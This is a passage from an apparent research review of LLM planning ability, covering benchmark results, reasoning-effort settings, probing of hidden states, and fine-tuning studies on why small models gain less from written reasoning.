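The highest score on everyday planning comes from the Bangla benchmark BanglaPlan, where Masud and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol got 98.7% right at its low reasoning setting. It recognised 99.6% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly rejected only 0.8% of the solvable ones. In Blocksworld, by contrast, o1-preview had missed most of the unsolvable problems. GPT-6 Luna, also at low effort, scored 85.1%, less than 5 points above the small open-weight Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning on. Luna did worse on problems with more conditions, finding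 the right plan for 96% of the easy solvable problems and 69% of the hard ones.

### Sliding puzzles in October 2026

In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) gave seven models a larger version of the 8-puzzle, with a 4-by-4 board and up to three blocked cells. They used 320 boards whose shortest solutions have 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and ran each model three times on each board. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, and the model had to write it all at once, without tools or examples.

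| Model | Solved | Made an illegal move | Legal moves, goal not reached | Found a shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 1.8% | 14.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 1.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 4.8% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 3.4% | 40.5% | 0.8% |

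The three strongest models also solved all 80 harder boards, which need 50 or 60 moves, but their solutions were inefficient. Astra used an average of 71 more moves than necessary and Opus 5.5 used 99 more, so a typical solution was more than twice as long as it had to be.

The boards are easier than random ones. Cheng and Ling chose only boards that have a solution in which every move brings a tile one step closer to its place, because this let them prove how long the shortest solution is. On most random boards, some tiles first have to move away from their places. The perfect scores therefore aren't directly comparable to GPT-5-Thinking's best score of 30% on random 8-puzzles.

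Cheng and Ling interpret legal plans that miss the goal as failures of planning, separate from failures to follow the rules. But the notation records each move only as a direction for the gap, so a model can keep every move legal by tracking the gap, even if it has lost track of all the numbered tiles. Some of the 14% to 41% of plans that were legal but missed the goal may therefore come from poor state tracking.

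Fewer planning studies have tested the newest models. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a test in which models act in a physical environment, Claude Fable 5.2 achieved 13 of 60 goals. On the 59 tasks that every system attempted, it achieved 12, GPT-6.1 Sol 8 and GPT-6 Astra 7. The tasks require a model to see, remember and handle objects as well as plan, so the low scores don't contradict the perfect ones on written puzzles. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), in which ten agents played visual puzzles through a screen, found that performance fell as the number of steps required grew. In one game, GPT-6 Astra needed 65 changes, while the human player needed 431. In another, no agent cleared more than four of eight hard levels that the human completed.

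### Turning up the effort

Many frontier models now have a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as none, low, medium and high. Comparing a model's results across these levels comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than comparing model generations, because the model stays the same.

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, used it on 100 mazes shown as images. The model had to say whether the goal was reachable and, if so, give a shortest path. These are the numbers of mazes solved:

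| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | – |

Low-effort reasoning raised the number of mazes GPT-5.5 solved from 15 to 92 out of 100, a larger gain than any chain-of-thought prompt produced in the earlier planning experiments. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved all eight nearly empty mazes but only 7 of the other 92, so it could read the images but failed to find a path. With reasoning, the models typically copied the image into a text grid and then searched it step by step. GPT-5.5 used about 100 tokens per maze without reasoning, 1,000 at low effort and 2,100 at medium effort, which solved only four more mazes than low effort.

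GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini had similar scores without reasoning, so they are a fair test of whether the smaller model gains less. Low-effort reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 73 mazes and GPT-5.4-mini's by 41. If each maze is treated as a chain of independent steps, reasoning cut errors per step about thirteenfold for GPT-5.4 and about three and a half times for mini. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model, and mini has closed weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about small open-weight models.

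The Claude models hardly benefited from more reasoning because they misread the images. When Rodríguez Salgado gave them the correct grid as text, Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 6% to 80% and Opus 4.7's from 31% to 90%. On the ten largest mazes, GPT-5.5 hit its token limit at medium effort and solved only four.

#### When more effort adds little

*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar bottleneck in robot control. GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot on 20 tasks, three times each at every effort level, and succeeded in 58.3% of runs at medium effort, 51.7% at high and 65.0% at extra-high. Wu and colleagues conclude from the dip that more reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to better actions. But the scores correspond to 35, 31 and 39 successes out of 60, and differences of that size could easily be chance.

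They also added a separate step in which the model first broke the task into subtasks. The success rate was 61.7% with this step and 65.0% without it, and the runs took 16.5 minutes instead of 13.9. The gap in success is again only two runs, so the step probably made little difference. Sharper images clearly helped, raising the success rate from 65.0% to 83.3%. Astra seems to have failed mostly by misjudging where objects were.

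Reasoning can also take up time or steps that the task needs. In *LOLPlay* (2026), which tests models in the real-time game *League of Legends*, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low reasoning effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, while its response time more than doubled. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, going from low to high effort helped five of ten models, left four unchanged and hurt one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning and used up its 20 steps.

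On long data-analysis tasks, extra reasoning effort improved results more reliably. *Argo-Bench* (2026) found that the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort, gaining 1.9 to 11.5 points from high to extra-high. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max peaked at medium. Qwen has a shorter context window than the others, and its long reasoning at higher effort filled it sooner.

A model can score higher overall with more reasoning effort and still fail problems it solved with less. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on mathematics, science, programming and work in a computer terminal. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on the terminal tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight it had solved before. Repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that such reversals are about as common as expected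 by chance. The extra cost is more certain, since the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every level.

Switching reasoning off didn't always save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per terminal task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much because it reprocessed its growing history with every call.

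Sun and colleagues had the best results when they started at the lowest reasoning effort and raised it only after a check showed that the answer was wrong. This matched or beat the highest setting for every model and benchmark they tried. The method needs a reliable check, which many tasks lack. VAL provides one for formal planning problems, so a user can start at the lowest setting and use longer reasoning only on the problems that need it.

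## Why small models may gain less

In most of the experiments that varied model size, written reasoning helped large models more than small ones. In Blocksworld, for instance, AoT+ greatly improved the results of Llama 3.1 405B but barely changed those of the 8B model. There are exceptions, such as the tool-use tasks on which thinking improved Qwen3 8B's results but worsened Qwen3 32B's. Two explanations are plausible for the cases where small models gain less.

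A small model may lack an ability that the written steps depend on. If it cannot reliably work out which blocks are clear after a move, its notes will contain mistakes, and asking for more notes produces more mistakes. Call this the missing-ability explanation. Alternatively, the model may have the ability while the prompt fails to bring it out, for instance because the model copies the form of the examples and ignores their method. Call this the prompting explanation. The two lead to different predictions:

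| Test | If the ability is missing | If the prompt is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's internal numbers | They hold little information about the right answer | They hold the right answer even when the model outputs a wrong one |
| Put the result of a hard step in the prompt | Large gain | Little gain |
| Train on a modest number of examples | Little gain | Large gain, since the examples only have to show what is wanted |
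| Test the trained model on larger or unfamiliar problems | The gain fades | The gain carries over |

Both explanations could be true, each for a different skill. Reasoning improved the ability to follow actions step by step but barely changed the ability to list what is reachable.

### What the hidden states contain

At every layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. In Qwen3.5 27B the list has 5,120 entries. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on such lists. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "valid" if the total is high enough:

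$$w \cdot h + b > 0,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The language model itself doesn't change. Since a weighted sum can do very little computing of its own, a probe that predicts well is evidence that the information was already in the hidden state.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a candidate answer to a planning question was valid. They compared each prediction with the model's own judgement of the same answer. The probes were right 66% of the time and the models 50%. From these two figures and the error rates in the paper, one can fill in the whole comparison:

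| | Model's judgement right | Model's judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

The researchers call the 32% "externalization failures", meaning that the hidden state held the right judgement but the output did not express it. These failures were most common on questions about what state follows an action. On these questions, the probes were right 88% of the time, and 45% of all cases were externalization failures. Taken at face value, this supports the prompting explanation for state tracking, because the models' hidden states seem to contain more information about the next state than their outputs express.

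The 50% is suspiciously low, though. If half of the candidates are valid, guessing would do as well. The models did much better on the same study's yes/no questions, with 85% correct on the next state. Replacing the model's judgement with a coin flip would also have produced about 33% externalization failures, almost exactly the share observed. The gap between probe and output may therefore reflect how the researchers asked for the judgement more than what the models can do.

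The probes did worse on questions about reachability. They were right 71% of the time about which facts can ever become true, but only about 58% of the time about landmarks and about which actions can ever become possible. On those last two, a better prompt apparently had little knowledge to bring out. The probes may have missed some, though, because a hidden state can hold information in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

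These figures are averages over all the Qwen3.5 sizes, so they can't be used to compare small models with large ones. A separate analysis compared the 9B and 27B models by training probes to predict how difficult each question is on the two abilities. Each probe was tested on a task whose questions were all left out of its training. The average squared error was 3.29 for the 9B model and 2.72 for the 27B model, against 4.00 for a baseline given only the task each question belonged to. The researchers read this as a sign that larger models represent planning difficulty more explicitly.

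But the larger model's lead disappeared after controlling for four surface features, including the number of actions and the length of the plan. The errors were then 3.37 for the 9B model and 3.60 for the 27B model, so the lead seems to have come mostly from information about problem size.

### Supplying the answer to the hard step

The same researchers tested more directly which step the models fail at. To answer a question about reachability, a model has to understand the problem, work out everything that can be reached, and use the result to find the answer. In one condition, a program built on the planner Fast Downward did the second step, and the researchers put its complete list of reachable facts (or, for one task, reachable actions) into the prompt. In another condition, the model wrote its own Python program to produce the list, and the researchers ran it.

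They did this with Qwen3.5 27B and with Gemma 4 12B, on 130 questions per task:

| Question | Model | Own reasoning | Own program | Full list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts can become true | Qwen3.5 27B | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% |
| | Gemma 4 12B | 46.9% | 16.9% | 66.2% |
| Name a landmark | Qwen3.5 27B | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% |
| | Gemma 4 12B | 57.7% | 13.1% | 59.2% |
| Which action can never become possible | Qwen3.5 27B | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
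| | Gemma 4 12B | 7.7% | 2.3% | 8.5% |
| What state follows an action | Qwen3.5 27B | 76.2% | 13.1% | 74.6% |
| | Gemma 4 12B | 77.7% | 3.1% | 76.2% |

The full list helped both models with the question most directly related to it but hardly helped with the others. This matches the missing-ability explanation's prediction that the models can use a correct list but have trouble producing one. The landmark result is unsurprising because a list of everything reachable doesn't show which facts every plan must pass through. The small gain on the third task is harder to explain, because the list of reachable actions should have made that task much easier.

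The list also helped the smaller model more, cutting Gemma's deficit from 10 points to 4. This is weak evidence about size because it compares only two models, from different developers. But it is what we would expect if small models fall behind mainly in writing down correct intermediate results.

A low score in the program condition doesn't prove that a model cannot enumerate, because writing a correct program is evidently difficult in its own right. In 68 of the 130 questions about reachable facts, Qwen's program described the problem wrongly or enumerated it wrongly. Whenever a program's enumeration was correct, which happened for 325 of all 1,040 questions, the final answer was correct too. But Qwen's score also fell from 76% to 13% on predicting the next state, a task it handles well by reasoning. Gemma also used up the entire 32,768-token budget in about half of its attempts, compared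 with 3% of Qwen's, and for 35% of the questions it never produced a program that ran.

#### Wrong and incomplete lists

The researchers also altered the list to support the wrong answer, which lowered Qwen's score by 22.8 points (95% interval 12 to 33) and Gemma's by 28.5. Irrelevant text of the same length did not change the scores, so the added length did not cause the effect.

A partial list, with only the facts that a short plan can reach, was almost as harmful. Qwen's score fell from 55.4% with no list to 36.9%, probably because the model treated the missing facts as unreachable.

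These results suggest that a model relies on notes once they are in the text, and that notes with errors or gaps can be worse than none. The same may happen when a small model writes its own notes. This could be why restating the blocks' positions helped Llama 3.1 70B but hardly helped the 8B model, though nobody measured how accurate the 8B model's notes were.

#### A prediction that failed

The researchers predicted before the experiments that supplied lists would mainly correct questions that both the probe and the model got wrong, where the knowledge seemed to be absent. The lists corrected 14.3% of those questions and 12.2% of the questions that only the model got wrong, a difference well within chance. Either the probe doesn't separate missing knowledge from unexpressed knowledge, or that distinction has little to do with whether a list helps. In both cases, the probe results deserve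 less weight than the results from supplying lists.

Some evidence also supports the prompting explanation. When the models repeatedly analysed their failures and tried again, Qwen's score on landmarks rose from 53.8% to 65.4% and Gemma's from 57.7% to 66.2%. The full list had not produced these gains. Part of the improvement may come from the additional attempts.

### Training a small model on plans alone

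Training can show whether a small model is able to plan at all. Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned the small Gemini 1.0 S on about 25,500 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. Each problem came with a shortest plan from Fast Downward and no reasoning.

This model solved few problems with prompting alone. It solved 3.7% of new problems of the same size when given one solved example, and 12.4% when given 70. After training, it solved 96.3%. It wrote no reasoning in either case. In Logistics, it solved 10.0% with 30 examples and nearly all problems after training.

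So a small model can learn to write valid plans directly, as theory allows, and Gemini 1.0 S lacked the training to do so. This rules out one version of the missing-ability explanation, in which small models have too few layers or parameters for such problems.

Training seems to have taught the model to plan at the problem sizes in its training data. If it had only brought out a general skill, the prompting explanation could account for the jump from 12% to 96%, but such a skill should carry over to larger problems, and it did so only up to a point. The model solved 81.6% of problems with eight or nine blocks, but only about a third of those with 8 to 20. If plans average 10 actions in the small problems and 40 in the large ones, the simple error model predicts that a model that solves 96.3% of the small problems should solve about 86% of the large ones. The drop in Logistics was even steeper.

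Bohnet and colleagues found that most plans for larger problems broke a rule in the early steps, which they interpret as the model getting overwhelmed from the start. But a constant error rate would also put most first errors near the beginning, because a plan can only make its first error at step 30 if the first 29 steps are correct. They also observed that the model had linked step numbers to actions, so that stacking and unstacking errors never occurred at the same step. The rules of Blocksworld impose that pattern. The hand starts empty, so every odd step has to pick up or unstack a block and every even step has to put one down or stack it.

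#### When training on answers does nothing

Masud and colleagues had a much less encouraging result with Qwen3.5 2B. They fine-tuned it on the correct answers to 834 of their 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla and tested it on the other 166, including 42 for which no plan exists.

The overall score rose from 2.4% to 27.1%, but the model found correct plans for only five of the 124 solvable problems (4.0%), up from four (3.2%). Nearly all of the improvement came from the model now answering "no plan exists" to 90.9% of the problems. Masud and colleagues suspect this happened because all unsolvable problems share one short answer, while every solvable problem has its own long one.

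Training on a few hundred examples did remove all the formatting errors, which had affected 18.7% of the answers. Fixing them uncovered almost no hidden planning ability, so the result separates the two explanations fairly clearly for this model.

The amount of training probably explains much of the contrast with Gemini. Bohnet and colleagues used about 30 times as many problems, all from one domain with four actions. The Bangla problems come in 100 types, so the model saw about eight examples of each. Masud and colleagues tried only one small model and one training recipe, and they call their finding suggestive.

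### Adding written steps to the training

Neither of these studies trained a model on written reasoning, but Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) did in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*. (Sukai Huang is also the first author of the paper with the probes.) They fine-tuned Qwen2 7B, a small open-weight model, on planning problems with and without written steps. To measure partial progress, they scored whether each plan was executable, meaning that every action is allowed at the point where it occurs, as well as whether it was valid.

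In domains outside the training data, state-tracking steps raised the share of executable plans from 75.5% to 100%, but the share of valid plans stayed at 0%. The written steps did not improve results on problems with long plans.

Executability is a much weaker requirement than validity. In any Blocksworld problem where A is clear and on the table, picking up A and putting it down again is an executable plan, whatever the goal. Writing out the state evidently helped the model follow the rules of an unfamiliar domain but gave it no information about which legal action leads towards the goal. The 2023 state-tracking prompt also lacks this information. Written steps may therefore improve a small model's bookkeeping without improving its search.

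#### Feedback on every step

In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains. They trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 in two phases. In the first, the models learned from correct and deliberately broken plans, each with an explanation of why its actions are or are not allowed. In the second, the models wrote their own plans as chains of state, action and next state. VAL checked every step, and the models trained further on the results, for up to 15 rounds. The models got no feedback during the final test.

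These are the shares of valid plans on 100 problems per domain:

| Model | Domain | Before training | First phase only | Second phase only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Blocksworld | 28% | 78% | 72% | 94% |
| | Blocksworld, misleading names | 1% | 32% | 17% | 64% |
| | Logistics | 11% | 23% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | 35% | 41% | 76% | 91% |
| | Blocksworld, misleading names | 3% | 17% | 19% | 59% |
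| | Logistics | 6% | 27% | 51% | 78% |

After training to write correct steps, an 8B model gained 63 to 68 points and GPT-4 gained 56 to 72. The 8B model then planned as well as GPT-4, although the two had differed in how much prompting helped them. This would be expected if the small model's problem had been the quality of its steps.

The GPT-4 rows need caution because Verma and colleagues are very unlikely to have trained GPT-4 the same way as Llama. GPT-4's weights are closed, and the team ran its experiments on two consumer graphics cards.

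The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the written steps, because both models trained with explanations from the first phase on and neither had a version trained on plans alone. Gemini 1.0 S reached 96% in ordinary Blocksworld without written steps, so Llama might have got close to 94% without them too. The gain on obfuscated problems is more interesting, because a model can't rely there on what it has read about blocks, but that test also lacked a comparison without reasoning.

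Verma and colleagues varied the feedback. In one version, VAL only marked each action as valid or invalid. In the other, it named the failed precondition or the effect that the model had got wrong. With 15 rounds, Llama solved 49% of the problems with misleading names when it got the simple feedback and 64% when it got the detailed feedback. In Blocksworld with ordinary names, the figures were 89% and 94%, a difference that could be due to chance. Correct information about individual steps seems to have mattered most when the names were misleading.

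They present the results as evidence that the skill generalises across domains, but they do not report separate scores for domains seen and not seen in training. That comparison would be useful because Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn report 0% in unseen domains.

### Reasoning copied from the wrong problem

If small models gain less because their steps are wrong, the content of the steps must matter. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) doubt that it does. In *Beyond Semantics*, they trained small models on reasoning written for a different problem.

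The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The researchers trained versions of a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One version was trained only on mazes and correct paths. Another was also trained on records of A*, a search algorithm that always continues from the cell that looks most promising. Each record listed every cell that the search considered or finished with. A third was trained on the same records shuffled, so that each maze was followed by another maze's search record and then its own correct path. The researchers later repeated the comparison on 50,000 mazes with Qwen3 8B, which was already pretrained on text.

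| Training text | From scratch, familiar mazes | From scratch, corridor mazes | Qwen3 8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3 8B, corridor mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct search, then path | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Search from another maze, then path | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The corridor mazes came from a different generating method, which favours long passages, and no model had seen this type in training.

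The models trained from scratch did as well with irrelevant searches as with correct ones, and far better with either than with no search. On another type of maze, with loops and open areas, the model with the shuffled records scored 89.1%, against 56.2% for the one with the correct records, and a second training run gave a similar gap. The model with the shuffled records still led after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, scoring 99.5% against 89.6% on the familiar mazes.

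The model trained on proper searches also gave correct answers after incorrect steps. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training, only 52% to 62% of its correct paths came after a valid search record. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit doesn't come from the meaning human readers see in the steps. They suggest that consistency matters more, because accuracy dipped when they shuffled only some of the records and recovered when they shuffled all of them.

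The results for Qwen3 8B suggest the opposite. Training on irrelevant searches gave slightly worse results than training on paths alone on both types of maze in the table, while correct searches added 21 points on the corridor mazes. So in this model, which was already trained on language, the whole gain came from the content of the steps. The researchers describe the results as broadly consistent with the other experiments because the model trained on irrelevant searches did far better than the model before maze training, which solved 1.3% of the familiar mazes. But the model trained on paths alone is the fairer baseline.

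The results for models trained from scratch may have a simpler cause. A search record can run to thousands of tokens, while a path is short. A model trained on paths alone therefore gets far less text about mazes in the same number of training steps, and may have learned too little to solve them. Qwen3 8B reached 99.7% when trained on paths alone, so it did not need the extra text. Valmeekam and colleagues raise the possibility that its earlier training had already included maze problems.

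Two experiments on prompts seem to support the sceptical reading. In Sel and colleagues' prompts, example searches made of random steps worked about as well as human ones. In Stechly and colleagues' prompts, coin-flip examples with mistakes worked almost as well as correct ones. But both experiments changed the examples a model learned from, not the steps it wrote for the problem it was solving. A model can learn from a flawed example that it should write steps, then write better ones. The misleading lists changed the text the model had in front of it when it answered, and they lowered scores by more than 20 points.

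*State over Tokens* (2025) describes written reasoning as an important part of the process that produces the answer, but not a faithful account of the computation behind it. A step can therefore affect the answer even if the model uses it differently from how a reader would interpret it.

### Weighing the two explanations

For questions about what can be reached, the evidence suggests that small models lack the ability. Probes found little knowledge of landmarks or impossible actions for prompting to bring out. Giving models a correct list helped with the question the list answered, and prompts that named the missing skill helped some models and hurt others. The training results are also consistent with this. A few hundred examples fixed the format but not the planning, while thousands of examples taught one domain, with smaller gains on larger problems.

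The evidence on state tracking is less clear. Written steps made every plan executable for a 7B model, and even 2B models followed actions better with reasoning switched on, so small models have some state-tracking ability for a prompt to bring out. The strongest evidence that models have knowledge of states that their answers don't show is the probe result on predicting the next state, but its baseline is implausibly weak. The prompting explanation is most secure for formatting failures, but these are the least interesting case because they aren't evidence about planning.

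Sorting models into those that have the ability and those that lack it may be too coarse. Under the simple error model, a language model that predicts the next state correctly 90% of the time does almost as well on a single question as one that does so 99% of the time, but much worse on a ten-step plan. Small models could gain less from written steps simply because each of their steps is somewhat less reliable and their errors stay in the text, where they cause further errors in later steps.

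If that is right, a small model should gain about as much as a large one once its steps are as accurate, whether through training or because a program such as VAL checks them. The results for Llama 3 8B suggest this, but they are not conclusive without a comparison model trained on plans alone. A direct test would use models of several sizes from one family, train two copies of each on the same problems, one with correct steps and one without, and test them on problems larger than any in the training. It would also record how often each written step is correct, which only a few of the studies so far have done.
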